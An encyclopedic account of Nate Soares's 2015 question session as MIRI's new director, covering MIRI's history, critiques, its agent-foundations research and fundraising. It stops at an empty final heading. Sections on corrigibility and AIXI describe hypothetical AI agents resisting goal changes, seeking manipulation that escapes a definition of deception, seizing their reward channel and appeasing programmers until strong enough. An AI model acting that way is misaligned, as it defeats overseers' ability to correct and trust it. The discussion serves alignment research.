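# Nate Soares's 2015 question-and-answer session on the EA Forum as MIRI's new director

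## The question session and MIRI in June 2015

On 11 June 2015 Nate Soares spent three hours answering written questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and work do the most good, and many of them debate this on the forum. Soares had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for ten days. MIRI was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Its staff thought future AI systems smarter than people could wipe out humanity if nobody solved that problem first.

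*I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (2015) was an "ask me anything" session, and the questions ranged from decision theory to whether Soares was single. Participants repeatedly pressed him on whether MIRI's plan made sense. MIRI has since turned away from that plan, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), readers were discussing its move into policy and outreach. The thread is therefore a record of what Soares believed while MIRI was still following the plan.

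### A change of director

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it then sold the conference to Singularity University. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011, and by the end of his tenure the institute did mostly mathematics.

On 6 May 2015, Muehlhauser (2015) announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. He said he was leaving because he liked doing research, and that he had been reluctant to give up a research position when the board asked him to run MIRI in 2011. He also promised to keep advising MIRI and donating to it, and the whole board backed Soares as his successor.

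According to *Introductions* (Soares, 2015), Soares was still working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and he received a job offer soon after. Over the next year or so he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. Six belonged to MIRI's technical agenda, a set of papers laying out the open problems the institute wanted to solve. He had led a robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but had never held a professional leadership post. When someone in the session asked what he would change, he said the biggest shift would probably be more engagement with mainstream academia, though he admitted that Muehlhauser would probably have pushed for that too.

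Soares took over at a good moment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines smarter than humans, in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". An accompanying document on research priorities cited MIRI's agenda extensively. FLI also set up a $10 million grant programme. On 11 June Soares still wrote of an FLI grant "if we get one"; by mid-July MIRI (2015) had listed itself and Bostrom among dozens of recipients. The change was abrupt for people in this field. Until the year before, Soares said, outsiders had seen alignment research as "fairly kooky", and journals had turned down several MIRI papers over their "weird AI motivation".

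All this attention fell on a research team of three. A fourth researcher, Jessica Taylor, was due in August.

### Three hours of questions

MIRI announced the session together with the change of director. Soares mentioned it at the end of his introduction on 31 May, and two days later *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* (2015) repeated the news on the forum, with some suggested reading. The thread opened on 10 June so that people could post questions in advance, and Soares answered from 15:00 to 18:00 Pacific time the next day. He also came back "for one more question", from Wei Dai, who asked how anyone could tell whether MIRI's work did more good than harm. His reply contains the fullest statement of his strategy in the thread.

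The forum's copy of Soares's thread has 128 comments. One participant, Ryan Carey, thanked him for answering more than 30 questions, and a few answers came from other people, including Rob Bensinger of MIRI. The remaining comments are questions, follow-ups and arguments among readers.

Some of the most interesting questions have no reply in the stored copies. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended an estimate that MIRI had a medium probability of success, and one person asked what the estimate was based on and what "success" meant there. Another wanted Soares's best account of Robin Hanson's case against a fast takeoff, which is a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, driven by the AI improving itself. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated the point with Yudkowsky at length, and MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky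 AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Somebody else, in a very long list of questions, asked whether Soares had any major disagreements with Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser about the future or about strategy. One reader remembered the old institute's outlook as desperation, thought the mood had become much more hopeful, and asked what had changed.

A stored copy can lack comments, so none of this proves that Soares avoided the questions. He touched on two of them elsewhere. He wrote that he "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff. When someone asked how likely MIRI was to be the first to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the breadth of human problem-solving ability) that could program better than any human, he answered "Not great" and added that MIRI was not trying to build one. But he did not address Hanson's own arguments in either remark, or say what would count as success for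 an institute that was not trying to build an AGI.

The June session was for people who wanted to get to know Soares better, as Soares (2015) explained when he reposted his introduction on LessWrong, the rationality forum from which MIRI drew much of its support. Several people asked about money, but MIRI's large summer fundraiser did not open until 17 July, five weeks later. MIRI held a later AMA, in October 2016, as part of a funding drive, and several of its staff answered questions. *MIRI update and fundraising case* announced that AMA during the drive, which ran from 16 September to 31 October.

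### The old institute's mistakes

One questioner asked what MIRI's biggest mistake was. Soares replied that the old institute "definitely made some obvious mistakes" and pointed to a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which Muehlhauser had just left MIRI to join.

Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought that, at the time, withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating. The post became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, even though the site's readers included many of the institute's supporters.

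Part of the critique dealt with the institute's theory. The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes so the machine can choose the action with the best expected score. It wanted to work out in advance how to make that function "Friendly", meaning close enough to what humans want. Karnofsky raised three objections.

- Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for a design's Friendliness, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and here a small error in the values, in their formal statement or in the machine's model of the world would be enough.
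- The institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out which action would maximise some quantity and shows the result to a person; an agent works it out and then does it. Google Maps proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way and would be far safer for it.
- The institute's scenario needed a sudden jump to AGI. If more specialised systems changed the world first, any theory worked out beforehand might turn out useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

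In the comments, a system administrator gave a good reply to the second objection, observing that tools turn into agents in everyday automation. Once a script answers a question reliably, its owner gives it the power to act so that they can stop having to look at it.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, and these charges also appear separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. He found few impressive endorsements, little effort to test the institute against objective achievements, and a belief among its staff and supporters in their own superior rationality, for which he saw no good evidence. The institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or theory. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him.

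Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that because he had no management experience, he read what the experts said about a problem, asked people who had already solved it, and did what they told him. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody from there had ever asked for their advice.

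The lessons Muehlhauser passed on to Soares come from this period. The first one Soares listed was to constantly try to systematise, automate or outsource busywork. Another was to attack the biggest constraint first, whereas most people try to do everything that seems important enough. He also listed relying less on his own models and more on advice from people who had succeeded at something similar, which is very nearly Muehlhauser's rule from 2012. Soares said it remained to be seen whether he had actually learned any of these lessons.

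These are all lessons about running an organisation. Soares conceded nothing specific on Karnofsky's objections to the theory, which is unsurprising because MIRI in 2015 was still trying to build a theory of that general kind. The advice about finding people who have done something similar was also hard to apply to the theoretical work. When asked whether anyone outside MIRI was working towards a theoretical understanding of highly reliable advanced agents, Soares answered "not to my knowledge, no".

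Karnofsky had also complained that the institute had not committed to being judged by any clear measures. Three years later Soares gave a list, which began with a joke ("number of FAIs produced", FAI being Friendly AI) and went on to papers written and published, conferences attended, team size, the number of people who had attended a workshop, and the number outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. It also included progress on the core technical problems, which Soares called "a very fuzzy metric". The list is an improvement, but most of the items count activity, which was not quite what Karnofsky was asking about. The outside results are probably the most informative item, because they depend on other people finding the problems worth working on.

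Soares named MIRI's "pretty big role" in getting long-term AI alignment onto the world stage as its biggest success, and the main lesson he drew was "don't disregard intellectual capital". The citations in the research priorities document partly support him, since MIRI had a list of open problems ready when a wider group of researchers wanted one. It is harder to say how much of the new attention MIRI caused, and in another answer Soares gave much of the credit to FLI and its conference. Karnofsky's change of mind is some evidence on this question. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned. He dropped that assumption as he got to know the field better, saw how it received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from Puerto Rico. People outside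 MIRI wrote that book and organised the conference, though MIRI had compiled its agenda in preparation for it.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

Another questioner asked why "Friendly AI research" had become "AI alignment research". Soares replied that Muehlhauser had written about the pros and cons of various terms, and that MIRI had then consulted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They settled on "AI alignment". Soares recalled that Russell had suggested the term, but wasn't certain.

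Other recollections mostly fit. In the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Bensinger remembered Russell suggesting the word to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Drafts of the technical agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. *[Resolved] Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the term to an essay from that November in which Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem", and Arbital's *AI alignment* also credits him with the longer phrase. But another participant in the forum discussion asked Russell at an event and reported that he denied coining the name. Perhaps Russell supplied "value alignment", MIRI shortened it, and his denial concerned the short form, but that is a guess. Bensinger explained that MIRI dropped "value" because it did not want people to mistake one part of the problem,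 getting a machine to learn human values, for the whole.

Soares still used the old name, "FAI", in several of his answers, along with "UFAI" for an unfriendly AI, one whose goals would lead it to destroy what people care about. He used other terms mostly without explaining them. A corrigible AI is one that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute, such as a distant digit of pi. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's equation for an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside its environment. A naturalized agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. "Agent foundations" is MIRI's name for its mathematical research on what it means for an agent to reason and act reliably.

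## The research programme: a formal theory of reliable agents

One questioner in June 2015 thought MIRI planned to work out a mathematics of logical uncertainty, build world-models from it, and then turn to human values. Soares replied that this was not quite right. He said that aligning an AI with human interests requires understanding how to build an AI aligned with anything at all, how to build one that helps people correct what they see as its flaws, and how to build one that can safely learn human values and intentions from training data. MIRI was dividing its time among all three, and he could not say which would produce results first.

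Most of MIRI's technical agenda dealt with making an AI aligned with anything at all. Soares and Fallenstein explained in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) that this problem offered the most questions a researcher could start on immediately. To show why it is hard, they described a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) whose task was to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a powerful search process will behave in the real world. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve. Their model was Claude Shannon's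 1950 description of an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can build that tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating.

Corrigibility had its own section in the agenda. By default, an agent has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because after the change it would do less to achieve its current ones. A penalty for deceiving the programmers does not help much, since the agent would then look for manipulation that falls outside the definition of deception. MIRI was studying a toy version, the "shutdown problem", which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares did not want anyone to write human values in by hand. He was more optimistic about "a few layers of indirection", meaning a system that works out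 what its makers intend.

### The diamond maximiser

Soares described MIRI's method as pretending that the problem was much easier, then working first on what researchers still would not know how to do. For example, they might imagine having a huge amount of computing power and wanting a machine to make as much diamond as possible, a goal far easier to describe than human values. MIRI's models often also assumed that the agent had plenty of time between actions and knew exactly which actions it could take.

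The exercise is useful because it removes two obvious explanations for the difficulty, slow computers and disagreement about ethics. Soares said that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued diamond.

One difficulty arises when a system changes its model of the universe. For example, a system might start with an atomic model, which its programmers use to write a utility function that gives one point per second for every carbon atom covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the system learns more physics and adopts a nuclear model, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The utility function still refers to "carbon atoms", but the new model has no such basic object.

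The programmers would like the system to deduce that the old carbon atoms correspond to atoms with six protons. It might also ask them how to value the different isotopes of carbon, a question that could not be expressed in the old model. But it could instead conclude that none of these six-proton nuclei is "true carbon". It would then assign no value to any real diamond and search the universe for a hidden store of true carbon. Learning better physics would have been enough to break the goal, without any change to the utility function.

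MIRI called this the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of kinds of things a model contains. The problem is harder if the model is just a long program that predicts well, because no part of it has to be labelled as an atom. Soares admitted that MIRI's papers treated the problem only shallowly, and he thought further progress partly depended on understanding how to build maps of the world with several levels.

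### AIXI and the missing agent

Giving the system a reward whenever people see more diamond, and letting it maximise the reward, might seem to avoid these problems. AIXI works this way, and Soares hoped that the next five years would produce a repaired version. He described this "fully naturalized AIXI" as a solid theoretical understanding of how to build a friendly AI by brute force, given absurd amounts of computing power. He called the five-year timeline "wildly optimistic" and said he would be thrilled by concrete progress on any one topic in the agenda.

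In Hutter's set-up the agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. The agent does not know what the environment is, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. At turn $t$, with a last turn $m$, it picks

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

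The last sum runs over all programs $p$ that output exactly these percepts when a universal computer $U$ runs them on the agent's actions. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaging over all the programs that fit what has happened so far and giving shorter programs more weight.

Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's percepts, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, so the agent gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pressing the left button earns 1 point if the short program is correct, pressing the right button earns 3 points if the long program is correct, and either press earns nothing otherwise. The left button is worth 0.8 points on average and the right button 0.6, so the agent presses the left one. If the next percept contradicts the short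 program, the agent discards it.

But these programs represent the agent only as a stream of incoming actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compared AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating them. AIXI can learn that low reward follows certain actions, but it has no hypothesis in which somebody rewires the machine so that its later choices no longer follow the rule. Nobody can simply add the missing hypotheses to the list, because the list contains only computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so no world containing it is on the list.

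Soares put the same complaint in terms of size. AIXI takes its weights from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that works because the reasoner is bigger than the environment. He wanted a model of good reasoning for a reasoner that is smaller than its environment.

The reward is also a problem, even for an agent that stands outside its environment. AIXI maximises a number that arrives through its input channel. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents that are very good at maximising this number to seize control of the channel, and thought that punishing attempts would only teach them to appease the programmers until they were strong enough to succeed. So AIXI does not solve the diamond problem. Soares said that AIXI is powerful enough that you could destroy the world with it, but that nobody knew how to use it to build something that maximises a quantity in the world.

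### Actions not taken, digits not computed

A deterministic program that is part of a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To choose well, it has to consider what would happen if it took each of the others, so researchers need to define what "would happen" means for an action the program provably does not take.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of a program. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the other copy's move as fixed, so defecting looks better by 2 points if the other copy cooperates and by 1 if it defects. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs can't make different moves, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each. Causal reasoning leads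 to the worse result because it compares outcomes that can't happen.

The claim that changing one copy's move also changes the other's depends on what counts as a copy, which is hard to define. The other program might be the same algorithm in a different programming language, or might make the same move only 98% of the time. Treating the 98% as a plain correlation makes cooperation worth 2.94 points and defection 1.08. That gives a sensible answer here, but MIRI wanted a general account of what would follow if a program did something it does not do. It called these hypotheticals "logical counterfactuals" and had no such account.

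The programme includes logical uncertainty for a related reason, because an agent smaller than its world cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, for example, should presumably give a 10% probability to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory rules this out, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explained in *Logical Induction* (2016). If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can never be less probable than something that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument shows that its probability must be zero.

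The agenda also covered agents that build or become something smarter than themselves. Such an agent cannot check its successor by predicting everything it will do, because then the successor would not be smarter. It also cannot easily prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent relying on such a system cannot prove that a successor using the same system is consistent.

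### Logical induction

MIRI published a substantial result on logical uncertainty in September 2016, fifteen months after the question session. Soares wrote the paper, *Logical Induction*, with four co-authors. The Future of Life Institute grant that he had been unsure of getting helped pay for the work.

The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a probability of 10% means that anyone may buy or sell the share at 10 cents. A slow process produces proofs as trading continues. Garrabrant and colleagues call the reasoner a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. More exactly,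 let $T_i$ be the trade on day $i$, and let $W$ be any assignment of truth values consistent with everything proved by day $n$. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, $W(T_1+\cdots+T_n)$, have a lower bound but no upper bound as $n$ grows.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has spent about $5 by then. Every later share costs 50 cents and pays a dollar, so the trader's profits grow without limit and the market fails the test. Similarly, if the market kept charging 20 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7", a trader could sell a thousand such shares for $200 and expect to pay out about $100. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the price has to settle at about 10 cents.

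The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. As a result, the reasoner's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. The reasoner learns patterns long before the proofs are available, and in most cases it learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones, which bears on the problem of trusting a successor. It can also handle the sentence "my price is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable, so the definition requires their orders to vary continuously with the price.

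The guarantees are weaker than an engineer would want, because they hold only in the long run and nobody can compute how long that is. They don't cover the 87,653rd digit in particular, since a logical inductor may still be giving silly answers at that point. Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal". It also can't be directed to work on a particular question.

"Logical Induction" also left the problem of counterfactuals open. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything can be derived from that supposition. A logical inductor eventually gives it probability zero, with no guarantee that its answers to such "what if" questions are reasonable. An agent faces the same problem when it considers an action it will not take. Still, Soares had said he would be thrilled by concrete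 progress on one topic within five years, and MIRI achieved that well before then.

### Other programmes, 2016 to 2024

Also in 2016, MIRI began a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which mattered most if variants of deep learning turned out to be enough for AGI. According to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI gave the original overview the title "Agent Foundations" partly to distinguish the two agendas. In its October 2016 question session, MIRI (2016) said its researchers worked on questions such as how one would safely use a powerful capability, like extremely good reinforcement learning, to achieve a concrete result. MIRI cancelled the second agenda when Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left, according to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki.

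Work on the older problems continued with *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where the same procedure runs. Copies of such an agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But the theory needs logical counterfactuals, which have no agreed mathematical definition. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is an informal survey of what makes an agent inside its world hard to formalise, and it shows that the project's researchers were still setting out the difficulties four years after 2015.

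By then MIRI was putting most of its effort into other work. In 2015 Soares had left "future-Nate" to decide whether to start a second team with a different approach. MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions, and most of this work stayed private. The public descriptions vaguely mentioned "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and parts of cognition whose workings people could see. Soares later explained that the aim was to find a practical basis for an alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks.

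In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the reason for giving up was that he thought the work was going too slowly for the time left before AGI. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, so the project was a much larger bet than the three researchers of 2015 could have made. Outsiders could hardly tell which of Soares's explanations was right, because so little of the work was public.

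The verdict applied to the 2017 directions, not to agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. MIRI highlighted two pieces of public work from 2020, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world, which is the problem with AIXI.

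The agent foundations team left in 2024, when MIRI changed its priorities. The leadership had considered making it an independent group with its own funding that stayed legally within MIRI, but decided to part ways because they no longer had enough hope in the research. Some readers objected that a halt to AI development, which MIRI now wanted, is only worth having if somebody uses the time, and that this was the sort of research to use it on. That is a fair objection, although MIRI did not rule out sponsoring other alignment work. The new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for money on behalf of several of the former staff but got relatively little, and it looked as if most would have to seek funding individually.

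### Embedded AIXI since 2015

In 2015, MIRI researchers including Fallenstein and Taylor published work that led to the nearest thing to a naturalized AIXI. They used a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the same oracle. When a definite yes or no would lead to a paradox, the oracle answers at random with suitable probabilities. If AIXI's hypotheses include programs with access to the oracle, they can also include worlds that contain agents like AIXI.

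Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated. There is an algorithm whose successive guesses converge on such an oracle's answers, so in principle one could run an approximation and stop it at any time. Wyeth and Hutter also tested the more obvious repair, having the agent predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. They proved that even when each percept copies the last action, the probability given to the true percepts shrinks to zero for some sequences of actions. But an adversary chose those actions in the proof, and the agent might never take them. After a standard adjustment to the probabilities, the method does learn every deterministic environment.

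*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a Google team that included Hutter, went further. Its agents consider whole universes that contain them, and are uncertain even about which program they are running. Such an agent treats a possible action as evidence about which universe it is in. When it faces its twin, it infers that the twin will do the same, so cooperating becomes rational. This avoids logical counterfactuals by reasoning from correlation, much like the 2.94 against 1.08 above. Whether it answers MIRI's question or replaces it depends on whether one accepts that acting on such evidence is rational. Under the more orthodox decision theory, it is not.

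Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are incomputable and predict one another consistently only if they all share the same oracle. They also note that an agent can become convinced that departing from its usual behaviour is a sign of living in a bad universe, in which case it never tries anything else and never learns whether it was wrong. They leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure.

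Soares had assumed unlimited computing power, so incomputability is less of an objection to this work. By his standard, it goes a good part of the way towards an agent that can reason about a world that contains it. It does not provide a reasoner smaller than its world, because the oracle performs computations that a small reasoner could not. The agents also still maximise a reward that arrives through an input channel, so a programmer who wanted an agent to make diamond would be no closer to building one than in 2015.

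## Donors' doubts, money and hiring

Two years before the question session, Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who now goes by Peter Wildeford, had argued that donors should not fund research like MIRI's. He agreed that the far future matters more than anything else, but he thought nobody knew how to change it reliably. He gave MIRI as an example of a "speculative" cause, one that might have an enormous effect but rests on very uncertain grounds. He planned to give to GiveWell's recommended charities instead. When someone in the thread asked about this argument, Soares wrote one of his longest answers.

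### The case against unproven causes

Hurford began by arguing that donors to a speculative cause have no measured results, so they have to rely on common sense and a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness. Such estimates have a bad record even for simple projects. One put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43. Hurford expected people to do much worse at estimating effects far in the future, because experts predict badly without feedback.

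He also thought people underestimate how easily long plans fail. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, has only a 35% chance of success. Hurford granted that some biases make people take speculative causes too lightly, but on balance he expected the errors to favour these causes, since no evidence comes in to correct an exaggerated claim.

Hurford also disliked bets with unknown odds and thought speculative causes were bets of this kind. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and the prize is $100, but the chance of winning could be anything from 1 in 150 to 1 in 10. The ticket returns 67 cents on average at the low end and $10 at the high end, so it could be a waste of money or a bargain. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because a donor who wants the best expected result can average over the possible odds and may well buy the ticket.

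Some supporters of speculative causes replied that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the causes would still be better than the alternatives. Hurford countered with the example of Moody's, a credit rating agency that raised its estimated default risk for some top-rated securities by 50% to be safe. Defaults turned out to be about 200 times more common than the agencies had claimed.

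He made an exception for donations that pay for learning whether something works, but he thought few promising organisations measured their own performance well enough for a donor to learn much.

### Soares's replies

Soares thought it was silly to call AI alignment work speculative when companies and governments were spending billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable. He compared it to a hypothetical proposal in 1942, with the Manhattan Project well under way, to start work on nuclear containment so that people could later use the energy safely.

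The analogy is a good answer to anyone who doubts the danger, but Hurford mainly doubted the remedy, and on that point the two cases differ. Physicists in 1942 had a fair idea of what they would have to contain, whereas Soares said elsewhere in the thread that MIRI was far from knowing what an AGI's architecture would look like. He also defended giving to alignment over global poverty with "back-of-the-envelope calculations", which Hurford distrusted, and said he knew no other way to compare the two.

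As for the remedy, Soares thought Hurford had picked the wrong reference class. He argued that people are bad at producing large social changes on purpose but have a good record in mathematics. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing provided foundations for computing, Shannon for information theory, and Andrey Kolmogorov for much of probability theory. Soares said he would welcome an attempt to test this claim with numbers. His list contains only successes, and Hurford had warned that people forget failed attempts. Even a fair count of successes and failures would answer only part of the question, because MIRI also had to finish its theory, and the theory had to apply to the machines people built.

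Soares accepted that any one team would probably fail, and argued for funding more teams in response. If ten teams each have a 5% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may fail together, and the chance may be barely above 5%. His reply is therefore a reason to fund teams with different approaches. Soares seems to have agreed, because the most ambitious plan in MIRI's fundraiser that summer was to start several groups working from "very different angles".

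### What a proof can test

Soares objected most firmly to the claim that theoretical work gets no feedback. Kolmogorov could check whether a piece of mathematics had the properties he wanted from "probability", and Soares said MIRI was doing the same with ideas such as logical uncertainty.

Soares's best example of concrete feedback came from work on corrigibility. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, had formally defined a "utility-indifferent" agent, which the designer compensates for being interrupted. If the agent expects 10 points for carrying on and 2 for being shut down, the designer adds 8 points to the shutdown case, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the technical agenda, then found a way that Armstrong's agent gives in to blackmail. Soares thought a proof that an idea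 doesn't work was about as concrete as feedback gets.

That is real feedback, and getting it took much less work than building the agent would have. The researchers learned that this definition did not give them what they wanted, but not whether anyone would ever build an AI with a utility function to which a designer could add 8 points. If engineers make powerful systems in some other way, both the definition and the objection to it may be irrelevant, and somebody has to study the systems to find out. Kolmogorov, by contrast, already knew that his subject was useful, because insurers and physicists had been using probability for generations by the time he published his axioms in 1933.

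Soares did discuss how MIRI's theory might not matter. Researchers might go straight to whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, or MIRI might finish too late. It might also be possible to build a safe AGI without understanding why it worked, but he did not consider this "likely enough to bet the universe on it". His case for the theory's relevance therefore depended on a forecast, which could not be checked by proof. His success metrics did not test relevance either, since none of them recorded whether anyone building AI systems had used a result.

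Hurford then said in the thread that he regretted writing mainly about what was "unproven". He had meant to ask whether work had tight feedback loops and whether people approached it experimentally, and he thought MIRI fitted this description in some ways but not in others. Another participant suggested that MIRI's work was incremental but not empirical. This seems right, because its researchers got quick answers from proofs but did not run experiments.

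Hurford had linked to his 2013 follow-up, *Where I've Changed My Mind on My Approach*. Someone, apparently Hurford himself, explained in a comment there that he did not insist on randomised trials. Apparently the same commenter, when asked how to become more certain about MIRI's impact, suggested more review by outside experts. Somebody more sympathetic to MIRI pointed out that outsiders may know too little to tell a good argument from a bad one. For example, the economist Russ Roberts had apparently felt reassured about AI after hearing a point about the theory of computation that, according to this commenter, was irrelevant to the danger.

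### Short of people, then short of money

One questioner in 2015 worried that new effective altruists reasoned their way to existential risk, then to AI, and then gave to MIRI with hardly any further thought. Soares said this hadn't been his experience. Potential donors often called MIRI to ask who in AI alignment needed money most, and the year before, MIRI had sent several of them to FHI, which had a larger funding gap. MIRI deserves credit for referring donors elsewhere. But donors who call to ask are already thinking about where to give, so Soares would have learned little from them about the donors who don't call.

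Another participant suggested that small donations mattered less now that Elon Musk was funding the field. Soares disagreed. He said that MIRI's most committed individual supporters took well-paid jobs in order to donate, and that ten more people giving as much as they did would match the Thiel Foundation's annual contribution.

When asked whether people or money limited MIRI more, Soares said it was short of talent but would probably be short of money again by the end of the year. He expected to find researchers through four or five summer workshops and a fellowship programme in July, and thought he might hire "a handful" before 2016.

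The Future of Life Institute grant turned out to be worth $250,000. MIRI set five targets for its summer fundraiser and described what it would do if it reached each one.

| Target | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Keep its current activities going and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Grow to about ten core researchers, and perhaps hire one or two specialists in type theory |
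| $1.5 million | Recruit top mathematicians worldwide and offer more competitive jobs |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, hold specialised conferences and run programming tournaments |
| $6 million | Split the research team into several groups with different approaches |

The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. That was enough for the second target but less than half of the third. Two new researchers were due to join the existing three that summer.

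Soares's forecast was roughly right, though MIRI was not about to run out of cash. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in $1.6 million. In 2016 it had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending. But another $1.5 million a year would have let it hire four to six more researchers, so by then money was limiting its growth. MIRI's autumn fundraiser in 2016 also went slowly.

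The plan for the second target looks too optimistic in hindsight. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that nine core researchers, with four to eight supporting researchers and other staff, would need a budget of $3–4 million a year. MIRI was then spending about $2 million.

### Open Philanthropy's review

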